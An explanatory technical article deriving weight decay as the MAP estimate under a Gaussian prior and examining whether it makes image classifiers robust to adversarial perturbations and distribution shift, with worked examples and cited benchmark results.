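# Weight decay as a Gaussian prior, and whether it makes neural networks robust to perturbed and shifted inputs

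## Weight decay, perturbed inputs and shifted data: the basic terms

Weight decay multiplies each of a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, by a factor slightly below one at every training step. Each weight therefore shrinks towards zero unless the updates that fit the training data counteract the decay. In Bayesian statistics, this shrinkage corresponds to a Gaussian prior. Such a prior is the assumption, made before seeing data, that each weight comes from a normal distribution centred on zero.

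A network is robust if it still gives correct answers when its inputs differ from its training examples. Someone may alter an input to cause an error, or the data may shift without anyone intending harm, as when fog settles in front of a camera. Weight decay may make a network more robust because it keeps the weights small, and small weights multiply any change in the input by small numbers. Whether it does so in practice depends on the kind of change and, more than it should, on how one measures robustness.

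### A network, its loss and one training step

A classifier network is a function f(x; w). The input x is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image on a scale from 0 to 1, and w stands for all the weights. The network outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. In a linear classifier, each score is a weighted sum of the inputs. A deep network stacks many layers of such sums, with a simple nonlinear function between layers.

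Training lowers a loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct class a high score. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A gradient step moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose a weight is 2.0, its gradient on the current batch of examples is 0.5, and the learning rate, which scales the step, is 0.1. Without decay, the new value is 2.0 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.95. With decay of 1% per step, it is 0.99 × 2.0 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.93. The effect of decay compounds over many steps. If the weight's gradient is always zero, the weight falls to about 0.73 after 100 steps and below 0.0001 after 1,000. To stay at 2.0, it would need a gradient of −0.2 at every step to offset the 0.02 that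 decay removes.

In symbols, with η for the learning rate, g for the gradient and λ for the decay coefficient, the step is

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\, g_t .$$

Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, trace this form to a 1988 paper by Hanson and Pratt. They also restate the well-known result that, under plain gradient descent, weight decay takes the same steps as training with an L2 penalty, an extra term in the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The penalty has to be λ/(2η) times that sum. In the example λ/η is 0.1, so the penalty adds 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.2 to the gradient, bringing it to 0.7, and the new weight is again 2.0 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 1.93.

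L2 penalties and weight decay are not equivalent under Adam, a popular training algorithm that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Adam also divides the penalty's gradient by this size, so weights with large gradients shrink less than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter moved the decay outside the division and named the result AdamW.

Common software multiplies the weight decay coefficient by the learning rate before shrinking the weights, so coefficients from different papers can't be compared without their learning rates. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) surveyed methods for training robust image classifiers and found coefficients between 0.0001 and 0.0005, mostly with a starting learning rate of 0.1. At that rate, a coefficient of 0.0005 shrinks a weight by one part in 20,000 per step, ignoring momentum. *The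 Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical coefficient for language models trained with AdamW. This coefficient is hundreds of times larger, but the learning rates are far lower, so the decay is not stronger by the same factor.

### Why small weights might give stable outputs

If one input to a linear classifier changes by 0.1, a score changes by 0.2 when its weight on that input is 2.0, and by 0.05 when the weight is 0.5. In a deep network, each layer's output is the next layer's input, so these factors multiply, and small weights throughout keep the product small. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change, and the size of the weights sets an upper bound on it.

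Many small changes to a model's inputs can add up to a large change in its output score. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed this for a linear model in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If each of n inputs moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, and the weights have average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. With m = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the score rises by about 3.9, although each pixel changes by only a tenth of its range.

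Halving all the weights would halve that 3.9, but it would also halve the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. In a linear classifier (bias terms aside) the two effects cancel, so any perturbation that changed the prediction before still changes it. Weight decay therefore helps only if it steers training towards small weights that still keep the classes well apart.

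### Adversarial perturbations and how to measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, limited in size, chosen to make the model err. The limit matters, since without one an attacker could simply replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Most work on images uses one of two limits:

- An L-infinity limit of ε lets every pixel value change by at most ε.
- An L2 limit of ε applies to the whole perturbation: the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε.

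On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limits are 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers. Under the L2 limit, an attacker can change a single number by 0.5 or change every number by a little over 2/255. Under the L-infinity limit, the attacker can change every number by 8/255, which gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.7. Robustness figures under the two limits are therefore not comparable.

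The cheapest attack takes one step. Goodfellow and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, where training would use the gradient with respect to the weights, and move every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big).$$

This is the worst perturbation the limit allows for logistic regression, a linear two-class model. For a deep network it only approximates the worst perturbation, and the approximation is good only where the loss is nearly linear over the permitted range.

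Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. It usually starts at a random point within the limit, takes a short step, moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it, and recomputes the gradient. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD to attack networks and to make them more robust through adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs perturbed to raise its loss. One of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks had 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images. At a limit of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Accuracy was 64.2% when the attacker computed the seven-step perturbations on a separately trained copy, without access to the network itself.

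Each of these figures is a robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a specified attack of a specified size. Since they all describe one network, a robust accuracy means little without the name of the attack. It is also only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst perturbations of that size, because an attack may miss a harmful perturbation that exists.

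PGD can fail to find many of the perturbations that would fool a network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this to its fixed step size and its reliance on the cross-entropy loss. When a network's scores are very large, the probability of the correct class is so close to one that the gradient rounds to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Dividing all scores by a constant can make the attack work again without changing any prediction. One CIFAR-10 network in their tests kept 79.67% accuracy against an improved PGD on the cross-entropy loss, but 40.22% against a broader set of attacks. Weight decay can also change the scale of the scores, so anyone who compares decay coefficients with a weak attack risks mistaking a change of scale for a change in robustness.

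Croce and Hein proposed a remedy called AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four fail. On 49 published models, the suite gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the gap exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases. Croce and Hein offered it as a minimal test, not as the strongest possible attack. It remains in common use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it and calls it a popular benchmark.

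### Distribution shift and how to measure it

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and the distribution of the data the model is used on. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, it need not be chosen to cause errors, and it can be far larger. Much of the research concerns covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not. For example, blurring a photograph of a frog changes the input but not the correct label.

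Corruption tests apply such changes artificially. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test set for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at five severities. They also provided a CIFAR-10 version, CIFAR-10-C. The score is an average over corruptions, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst perturbation found for each image. Some papers report plain accuracy, and others report mean corruption error, which divides a model's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an early deep network, and averages the ratios.

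*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) is the counterpart for handwritten digits. It has 15 corruptions, including shifted digits, fog and stripes, each set at a strength that lowers accuracy but leaves the digit legible to a person.

In a change of domain, the test data come from a different source than the training data. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, trained networks on MNIST and tested them on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, after cropping the photographs and converting them to greyscale. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on STL-10, another photograph collection, using the nine classes the two share. The score is ordinary accuracy on the new set.

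In subgroup shift, the kinds of example stay the same but their proportions change. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds data set by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appear over water, so a network can do well by recognising the background instead of the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A second task is to recognise hair colour in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which few of the blond people are men.

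The measure here is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the subgroup of the test data where it does worst. The model's expected accuracy on any mixture of the same groups is at least this high.

### Why clean accuracy is a poor guide

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. It can be close to perfect while these other measures are poor. None of the models below had adversarial training or special treatment for rare groups.

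| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Harder test | Accuracy on it | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST 3s against 7s | 98.4% | One-step attack, L-infinity 0.25 | 1% | Goodfellow and colleagues |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.2% | One-step attack, L-infinity 0.3 | 6.4% | Mądry and colleagues |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.22% | MNIST-C, average of all corruptions | 91.21% | Mu and Gilmer |
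| Same network | 99.22% | MNIST-C, shifted digits only | 56.33% | Mu and Gilmer |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 97.3% | Worst group | 60.0% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 94.8% | Worst group | 41.1% | Sagawa and colleagues |

A model with high clean accuracy can still fail on adversarial perturbations, shifted inputs and rare groups, for different reasons. Clean accuracy depends on which side of a decision boundary each test input falls, while an adversarial perturbation exploits how near the input is to the boundary. Corruptions and new domains produce inputs unlike any in the clean test set. Rare groups are in the data but barely affect average accuracy. For example, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training images, so in test data with the same proportions a model could misclassify all of them and lose little more than one percentage point.

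Models with higher clean accuracy are not reliably more robust. Among the defended CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested, one with 93.52% clean accuracy had a robust accuracy of zero, while another with 89.69% clean accuracy had a robust accuracy of 59.53%. On ImageNet, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that clean error fell from 43.5% for AlexNet to 23.9% for the later ResNet-50, but the extra error that corruption causes hardly changed.

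Robustness of one kind does not guarantee robustness of another. Three adversarially trained networks averaged only 79% to 81% accuracy on MNIST-C, well below the ordinary network in the table. On brightened images, one of them scored 10.36%, about the rate of random guessing among ten digits. Mu and Gilmer cite earlier work on a likely cause. A network can resist small changes to MNIST pixels by rounding each pixel to black or white at the halfway point, but this fails when the whole image is lighter. On CIFAR-10-C, however, earlier researchers had found that adversarial training helped. Any claim that weight decay "improves robustness" therefore needs to specify the test.

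### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical proof can bound how much a network's output changes, for every input. The bound is of little use if it is far larger than the margin, or if the proof's assumptions fail for the networks people use.

To isolate the effect of weight decay, researchers can train networks that differ only in the decay coefficient and then attack each one. The results apply only to the networks and attacks tested, and a stronger attack may overturn them. Adversarial training must be tested separately because its training data already include perturbed inputs. Pang and colleagues report that a slightly different decay coefficient can cut robust accuracy by more than 7% in that setting, enough to hide the gains from a new defence. Tests on subgroups, misleading features and new domains cover changes that can't be described by a limit on changes to pixel values.

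The posterior is the distribution over weights given the prior and the training data. Training with weight decay yields a single setting of the weights, which under a Gaussian prior approximates the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the point where the posterior density is highest. Averaging predictions over many posterior samples shows whether any robustness comes from the prior or from using a single estimate. Experiments on large pretrained models can show whether findings from small image classifiers hold for the systems now in use, but the compute needed for each training run limits how many decay coefficients can be compared.

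## How a Gaussian prior on the weights becomes weight decay

Under a Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate of the weights minimises the training loss plus an L2 penalty. The proof is short, and it also gives the prior width that corresponds to a given decay coefficient.

### From Bayes' rule to the squared-weight term

Let D be a training set of N examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ. Bayes' rule gives the posterior as

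$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)} .$$

The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the training labels, p(w) is the prior, and p(D) does not depend on w. Maximising the posterior density is the same as minimising its negative logarithm:

$$-\log p(w\mid D) = -\log p(D\mid w) - \log p(w) + \text{const}.$$

If the examples are independent, the likelihood is a product of N probabilities, so its negative logarithm is a sum of N terms. Each term, ℓᵢ = −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w), is the cross-entropy loss on one example.

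Now suppose each weight has a normal prior with mean zero and variance σ². Its density is proportional to exp(−w²/2σ²), and the logarithm undoes the exponential. With ‖w‖² for the sum of the squared weights,

$$-\log p(w)=\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{const}.$$

The MAP estimate therefore minimises the summed loss plus ‖w‖²/2σ². Dividing everything by N does not move the minimum, and it turns the sum into the average loss that training code uses:

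$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(w)+\frac{1}{2N\sigma^2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

Comparing the last term with a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² gives

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{N\sigma^2}.$$

Here λ is the coefficient that common software multiplies by the learning rate η. If λ means the fraction of each weight removed per step, the right-hand side must be multiplied by η.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. With λ = 0.0005, Nλ is 25, so the prior variance is 1/25 = 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.2. About 95% of the prior's probability lies between −0.4 and 0.4. A weight of 1.0 adds 12.5 to the negative log posterior, but a reduction of 0.00025 in the average loss would offset this.

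The same λ stands for a much narrower prior on a larger data set.

| Training examples | λ | Prior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.0005 | 0.20 |
| 50,000 | 0.0001 | 0.45 |
| 1,200,000 | 0.0005 | 0.041 |
| 1,200,000 | 0.0001 | 0.091 |

To keep the prior's standard deviation at 0.2 when the training set grows from 50,000 to 1.2 million examples, λ must fall from 0.0005 to about 0.00002.

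### A regression with one weight

A model with a single weight can be solved exactly. Suppose y = wx plus Gaussian noise of variance s². The negative log posterior is then, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_i (y_i-wx_i)^2+\frac{w^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the estimates without and with the prior:

$$\hat w_{\text{no prior}}=\frac{\sum x_iy_i}{\sum x_i^2},\qquad \hat w_{\text{MAP}}=\frac{\sum x_iy_i}{\sum x_i^2+s^2/\sigma^2}.$$

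For the three data points (1, 2), (2, 5) and (2, 3) with noise variance 1, the sum of xy is 18 and the sum of x² is 9, so the estimate without a prior is 18/9 = 2. A prior with variance 1 adds 1 to the denominator and lowers the estimate to 18/10 = 1.8. A prior with standard deviation 0.2 adds 1/0.2² = 25 instead, which lowers it to 18/34, or about 0.53. With a hundred copies of each point, the same narrow prior would lower the estimate only to 1,800/925, or about 1.95.

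The MAP estimate depends on the noise variance s² and the prior variance σ² only through their ratio, s²/σ². If a squared-error loss leaves out the noise variance, λ must therefore be s²/(Nσ²), and the prior's width can be calculated from λ only if the noise level is known. Cross-entropy is already a negative log probability, so its λ doesn't need the factor s².

### How strong should the decay be?

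The penalty was in use before this derivation became its standard justification, and some early work explained its benefits without a prior. In *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, Krogh and Hertz (1991) analysed a linear network trained on the outputs of another linear network. When there are fewer examples than weights, many weight vectors fit the examples perfectly and so have the same loss. They differ only along directions in which the training inputs do not vary. Any decay, however weak, shrinks the components along those directions to zero and leaves the shortest weight vector that fits. Krogh and Hertz state that this choice is the best one on average.

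They then added noise of variance s² to the teacher's outputs. Along each independent direction r, the expected squared error in the learned weights works out as

$$\frac{\lambda^2u_r^2+s^2A_r}{(\lambda+A_r)^2},$$

where uᵣ is the teacher's weight in that direction and Aᵣ measures how much the training inputs vary along it. The λ² term is the cost of shrinking a correct weight, and the s² term is the cost of fitting noise. The minimum lies at λ = s²/uᵣ², whatever the value of Aᵣ. Averaged over random teachers, the best λ is the noise variance divided by the teacher's mean squared weight. Their λ goes with a summed loss, so this is the ratio s²/σ² from the one-weight regression, with the teacher's real weights in place of an assumed prior.

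Krogh and Hertz studied ordinary test error, but their result also bears on distribution shift. Under covariate shift, the test inputs vary more along some directions and less along others. For random teachers whose weights have equal variance in all directions, this changes only how much each term contributes to the expected test error. Since one λ minimises every term, it remains the best λ after the shift. This is close to the best case for weight decay, and it depends on a linear model and a correct prior.

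For networks with hidden layers, Krogh and Hertz could only approximate the network as linear near a solution, and they could not prove that the shortest solution is the best. They tested the idea on NetTalk, a task of pronouncing English text, using a network of about 8,400 weights and training sets of 400 to 5,000 words. A decay coefficient of 0.00008 clearly lowered the squared error on 1,000 other words, and it lowered the share of wrong phonemes by less. Coefficients of 0.00005 and 0.0001 gave much the same curves.

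Outside a simulation, nobody knows the teacher's weights. MacKay (1991), in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, estimated the prior's width from the training data instead. He wrote the prior as a precision α = 1/σ² and asked which α makes the observed data most probable once all possible weights have been averaged over:

$$p(D\mid\alpha)=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w\mid\alpha)\,dw .$$

MacKay calls this quantity the evidence. A very wide prior spreads its probability over weights that mostly fit badly, while a very narrow one leaves almost no probability for the weights that fit well. The evidence peaks somewhere between. If the posterior is roughly Gaussian around its peak, the best α satisfies

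$$\alpha=\frac{\gamma}{\lVert w\rVert^2},\qquad \gamma=\sum_a\frac{h_a}{h_a+\alpha},$$

where the hₐ are the curvatures of the summed loss along its principal directions. Each term in γ lies between 0 and 1. It is near 1 when the data determine that direction and near 0 when the prior does, so γ counts the parameters that the data determine. Training alternates between fitting the weights and updating α.

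In the three-point regression the curvature is 9. Starting from α = 1, the weight is 1.8, γ is 0.9 and the new α is 0.9/1.8² = 0.28. Further updates converge to α = 0.257, a prior standard deviation of 1.97, and the weight rises to 1.94. A single weight is little evidence about a distribution of weights, but the calculation shows that a standard deviation of 0.2 is far too small for these data.

In a later account, MacKay lists as practical advantages that the method needs no validation set and can tune many coefficients at once during training. Thodberg, in *Bayesian Backprop in Action*, applied it to spectroscopy and reported that the networks with the highest evidence generalised well. MacKay had found the same on an interpolation problem with a hundred networks of varying complexity. But when he forced all weights to decay at the same rate, as the simple formula λ = 1/(Nσ²) assumes, the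 correlation between evidence and test error became much poorer.

The method is also hard to apply to large networks, because the full matrix of curvatures for a million weights has 10¹² entries. Choosing λ on held-out data is usually easier. Neither method measures robustness, since the evidence is computed from the training data and a held-out set from the same source measures clean accuracy. The λ chosen by either method may therefore not be the best under attack.

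### The penalty as a code length

The same sum of squares appears in the minimum description length approach, which treats learning as a problem of sending messages. Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman (1990), in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, used this approach to get a different weight penalty and noted that the penalty could be read as a prior. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, worked out the case of ordinary weight decay.

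They imagine a sender who has the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender trains a network, transmits its weights, and then transmits the network's errors, from which the receiver can reconstruct the correct outputs exactly. An efficient code spends −log₂ p bits on a value of probability p. If both parties round weights to a fine grid of spacing t and agree on a Gaussian code with variance σ², a weight w costs, in natural-log units,

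$$-\log t+\log\!\big(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma\big)+\frac{w^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Only the last term depends on the weight. Coding the errors with another Gaussian adds the squared error, divided by twice that Gaussian's variance, to the message length, so the weights that give the shortest total message are also the MAP estimate. With σ = 0.2, a weight of 1.0 takes 18 more bits to encode than a weight of zero, so training keeps the weight at 1.0 rather than zero only if that saves more than 18 bits on the errors.

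Hinton and van Camp regarded this code as crude because it transmits every weight with the same high precision, even when the network would work as well with a rough value. They proposed giving each weight a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and variance. The number of bits needed to transmit a weight is then the divergence of its distribution from the prior. Under a prior with standard deviation 0.2, narrowing a weight's distribution from 0.2 to 0.02 takes an extra 2.6 bits, so training makes a weight precise only where this reduces the errors enough to offset the extra bits. Unlike ordinary weight decay, this scheme retains a measure of how uncertain each weight is.

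### One point from a whole distribution

In the regression with prior variance 1, the posterior is a normal distribution with mean 1.8 and standard deviation 0.32. Weight decay returns only 1.8. This discards little useful information for this model, because the average prediction over the posterior equals the prediction at 1.8. A deep network's output is not linear in its weights, so a Bayesian model average can differ from the prediction at the MAP estimate.

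With many weights, the point of highest density can be very different from a typical draw. Take a million weights with a prior standard deviation of 0.2 and no data. The density is highest where all weights are zero, and a network with those weights gives the same output for every input, which makes it perfectly robust but useless. A random draw from the same prior has a squared length close to 1,000,000 × 0.04 = 40,000, so its length is about 200, and almost no draws are near zero. The argument that small weights make a network robust therefore applies to the peak of the density and does not automatically extend to networks drawn from the prior or the posterior.

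Changing variables also moves the peak, even though the data, the prior beliefs and the probabilities of all outcomes stay the same. In the regression, a negative weight is so improbable that one can write w = eᵘ and look for the most probable u. Converting the density from w to u multiplies it by eᵘ, which shifts the peak from w = 1.80 to w = 1.85.

Networks offer many such choices, which usually change the prior itself as well. Suppose the single weight is a product, w = ab, as in a linear network with one unit in each of two layers, and a and b each have a Gaussian prior of variance 1. The penalty is (a² + b²)/2. Its smallest value for a given w is |w|, so training penalises the absolute value of the overall weight instead of its square. The MAP estimate becomes 17/9, or 1.89. If the sum of xy had been below 1 in absolute value, the estimate would have been exactly zero, whereas a Gaussian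 prior on w itself gives zero only if that sum is zero. A Gaussian prior on the weights is therefore a different assumption about the function in a deep network than in a shallow one.

### What prior does AdamW have?

Under Adam, an L2 penalty keeps its Bayesian meaning. Since Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with that of the loss, it can come to rest only where their sum is zero. Those are the stationary points of the penalised loss, and the Gaussian prior is the one derived above. AdamW comes to rest somewhere else. Write sᵢ for the number by which Adam divides the gradient gᵢ of weight i. At rest, the step and the decay cancel:

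$$\frac{g_i}{s_i}+\lambda w_i=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad g_i=-\lambda s_iw_i .$$

This is the condition for a minimum of the loss plus (λ/2)Σsᵢwᵢ². Loshchilov and Hutter proved the equivalence for fixed sᵢ, and also proved that no single L2 coefficient can reproduce decoupled decay when the sᵢ differ. In Bayesian terms, each weight has its own Gaussian prior with variance 1/(Nλsᵢ), so weights with larger gradients have narrower priors. With N = 50,000 and λ = 0.1, the prior standard deviation is 0.45 for a weight with sᵢ = 0.001 and 0.14 for one with sᵢ = 0.01.

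This prior is odd because the sᵢ come from gradients on the training data and change at every step. Loshchilov and Hutter say that the result does not directly apply to practical versions of Adam. They favour an account by Aitchison, who treats training as tracking a moving target. The best value of each weight changes as the other weights change, and Aitchison assumes that before each batch this value shrinks by a small fraction and receives some Gaussian noise. The shrinkage is the decoupled decay, and the Gaussian assumption is about how the best weights move from one step to the next. Without data, the best value of each weight would settle into a normal distribution around zero, with a variance equal to the noise variance divided by about twice the fraction removed per step.

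An analysis by Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) suggests instead that AdamW minimises the plain loss subject to every weight staying between −1/λ and 1/λ. This is because Adam's rescaled steps have a size of about 1 when successive gradients agree, however small those gradients are, and the decay λw can balance such a step only when w reaches 1/λ in size. Decay does not move a minimum that lies inside these limits, so the matching prior is flat between them, not Gaussian. Chen and colleagues could not prove that AdamW converges to this solution.

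With noisy gradients, the weights may never get near those limits. Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, assumes that late in training the updates are independent of the weights. The expected squared length of the weights then settles at about

$$\lVert w\rVert^2\approx\frac{\eta\,C}{2\lambda},$$

where C is the average squared length of an update before scaling by the learning rate. With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and updates of typical size 1 per weight, the typical weight is about 0.07. The limit in the analysis by Chen and colleagues would be 10. Halving the learning rate halves the squared length in Chou's formula, whereas the location of a MAP estimate does not depend on the learning rate at all.

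So the formula λ = 1/(Nσ²) does not give a prior width for AdamW. Nor is AdamW's success evidence for a Gaussian prior. In Loshchilov and Hutter's image experiments, Adam's test error was 15% lower, in relative terms, with decoupled decay than with an L2 penalty, and it was the L2 penalty that targeted the Gaussian MAP estimate.

### What counts as N

The formula depends on N, the number of independent examples, which common training methods such as data augmentation make uncertain. Data augmentation shows the network altered copies of each image, such as crops and mirror images. If every CIFAR-10 image appears in ten versions, N could be anywhere from 50,000 to 500,000. The lower figure assumes that the copies add no information, and the higher one treats them as independent photographs. For λ = 0.0005, the prior standard deviation is 0.2 if N is 50,000 and 0.06 if N is 500,000.

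Early stopping ends training when the error on held-out data starts to rise, before the penalised loss reaches its minimum. Weights that start small have less time to grow, so stopping early acts much like additional decay. *A simple trick for estimating the weight decay parameter* (Rögnvaldsson, 1998) uses this similarity to choose λ. At a minimum of the penalised loss, the gradient of the unpenalised loss has the same length as λw, so dividing the length of that gradient at the stopping point by the length of w estimates the λ that would have held the weights there. The paper's formula has an extra factor of 2 because its penalty lacks the ½. A network trained with both decay and early stopping behaves as if its prior were narrower than λ implies.

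The coefficients that work best in practice do not follow the formula closely either. Loshchilov and Hutter found that longer training calls for weaker decay, although a prior should not depend on training length. They also compared CIFAR-10 with a downsampled ImageNet that has 24 times as many images. At an unchanged learning rate, a fixed Gaussian prior would require λ to fall by a factor of 24, but the best value was only about 5 times smaller than on CIFAR-10. Two data sets can't settle how λ scales, and Loshchilov and Hutter call their experiments on it "not very comprehensive", but a tuned λ evidently reflects what worked rather than a prior belief about the weights.

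### Do trained weights look Gaussian?

Hinton and van Camp doubted early on that one Gaussian was enough. If a task needs a few weights near 1 and the rest near 0, a single Gaussian describes them poorly, and encoding them takes more bits than necessary. They cite Nowlan and Hinton (1992), who replaced the single Gaussian with a mixture of several, fitted during training. This gave considerably better generalisation on some tasks, especially where the network needed only a few distinct weight values.

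*Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2021) examined the weights of image classifiers trained with stochastic gradient descent. In fully connected networks, where every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, the weights had heavy tails, meaning that very large values were more common than in a Gaussian distribution. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, neighbouring weights in a filter were strongly correlated. A prior that draws each weight independently from one Gaussian has neither property. Priors with these properties improved performance on several image data sets.

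Trained weights are not draws from a prior, since the data have already moved them, and pooling layers with different Gaussian widths would also produce heavy tails. The findings still matter for weight decay, because a Gaussian prior most heavily penalizes the few large weights that trained networks tend to have. For a weight of 1.0, a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.2 adds 12.5 to the negative log posterior relative to a weight of zero, while a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, adds only 7.1 at the same standard deviation. For a network that starts from pretrained weights, one can instead centre the Gaussian on those weights, so that the penalty applies to the distance from them.

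## How small weights limit changes in the output

In a linear model, the weights determine exactly how much a perturbation of a given size can change the score, but in a deep network they give only an upper limit, which is often too high to be a useful guarantee.

### Linear models and dual norms

A linear two-class model computes the score w·x + b, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. The largest change that a perturbation of size ε can cause is ε times the dual norm of the weights, which Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, define as

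$$\lVert w\rVert_* = \sup_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le 1} w\cdot\delta .$$

The dual norm depends on which norm limits the perturbation. Under an L2 limit, the worst perturbation is parallel to the weight vector, and the dual norm is the L2 norm of the weights. Under an L-infinity limit, the worst perturbation is the one-step attack, which moves every input coordinate by the full ε, and the dual norm is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

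If a score has one weight for each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, and each weight has size 0.05, the weights have an L2 norm of 0.05 × √784 = 1.4 and an L1 norm of 0.05 × 784 = 39.2. An L2 perturbation of 0.25 can therefore move the score by at most 0.25 × 1.4 = 0.35, while an L-infinity perturbation of 0.25 can move it by up to 0.25 × 39.2 = 9.8. The second change is 28 times larger because changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 7, which is 28 times 0.25.

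A Gaussian prior penalises the squared L2 norm of the weights, and the L2 norm limits how much an L2 perturbation of a given size can change the score. The prior controls the effect of L-infinity perturbations much less well, because that effect is limited by the L1 norm, which can vary widely among weight vectors with the same L2 norm. For example, a single weight of 1.4 with 783 zeros has the same penalty as 784 weights of 0.05, but an L-infinity perturbation of 0.25 can change the score by at most 0.35 in the first case and 9.8 in the second. The L2 penalty can also fall without improving L-infinity robustness. If two pixels always have the same value, splitting a weight of 1 equally between them halves the penalty but leaves the L1 norm at 1.

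The prior that matches the L-infinity limit is the Laplace distribution, whose negative logarithm grows with the absolute value of the weight. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) found that an L1 penalty protected a linear classifier from an L-infinity attack better than an L2 penalty with the same coefficient.

### Norm penalties as training against a worst case

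For one kind of linear classifier, a norm penalty is equivalent to training on perturbed data. A support vector machine uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), where the label y is +1 or −1. The loss is zero once an example lies on the correct side with a score of at least 1 in size. Xu and colleagues proved that adding a norm penalty to this loss gives the same classifier as minimising the loss under the worst perturbation of the training set, provided that all examples share one budget c. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) restates the result for a general norm. In the notation used here it is

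$$\min_{w,b}\ \max_{\sum_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le c}\ \sum_i \max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i-\delta_i)+b)\big)\;=\;\min_{w,b}\ \Big[c\,\lVert w\rVert_*+\sum_i \max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big)\Big].$$

The worst perturbation adds exactly c‖w‖∗ to the loss if no linear classifier separates the training data, as Xu and colleagues assume. Every choice of w and b then leaves at least one example on the wrong side, and using the whole budget on that example can raise its loss by c‖w‖∗. No other use of the budget raises the total loss more, because moving example i by δᵢ raises its loss by at most ‖w‖∗‖δᵢ‖, and these increases add up to at most c‖w‖∗.

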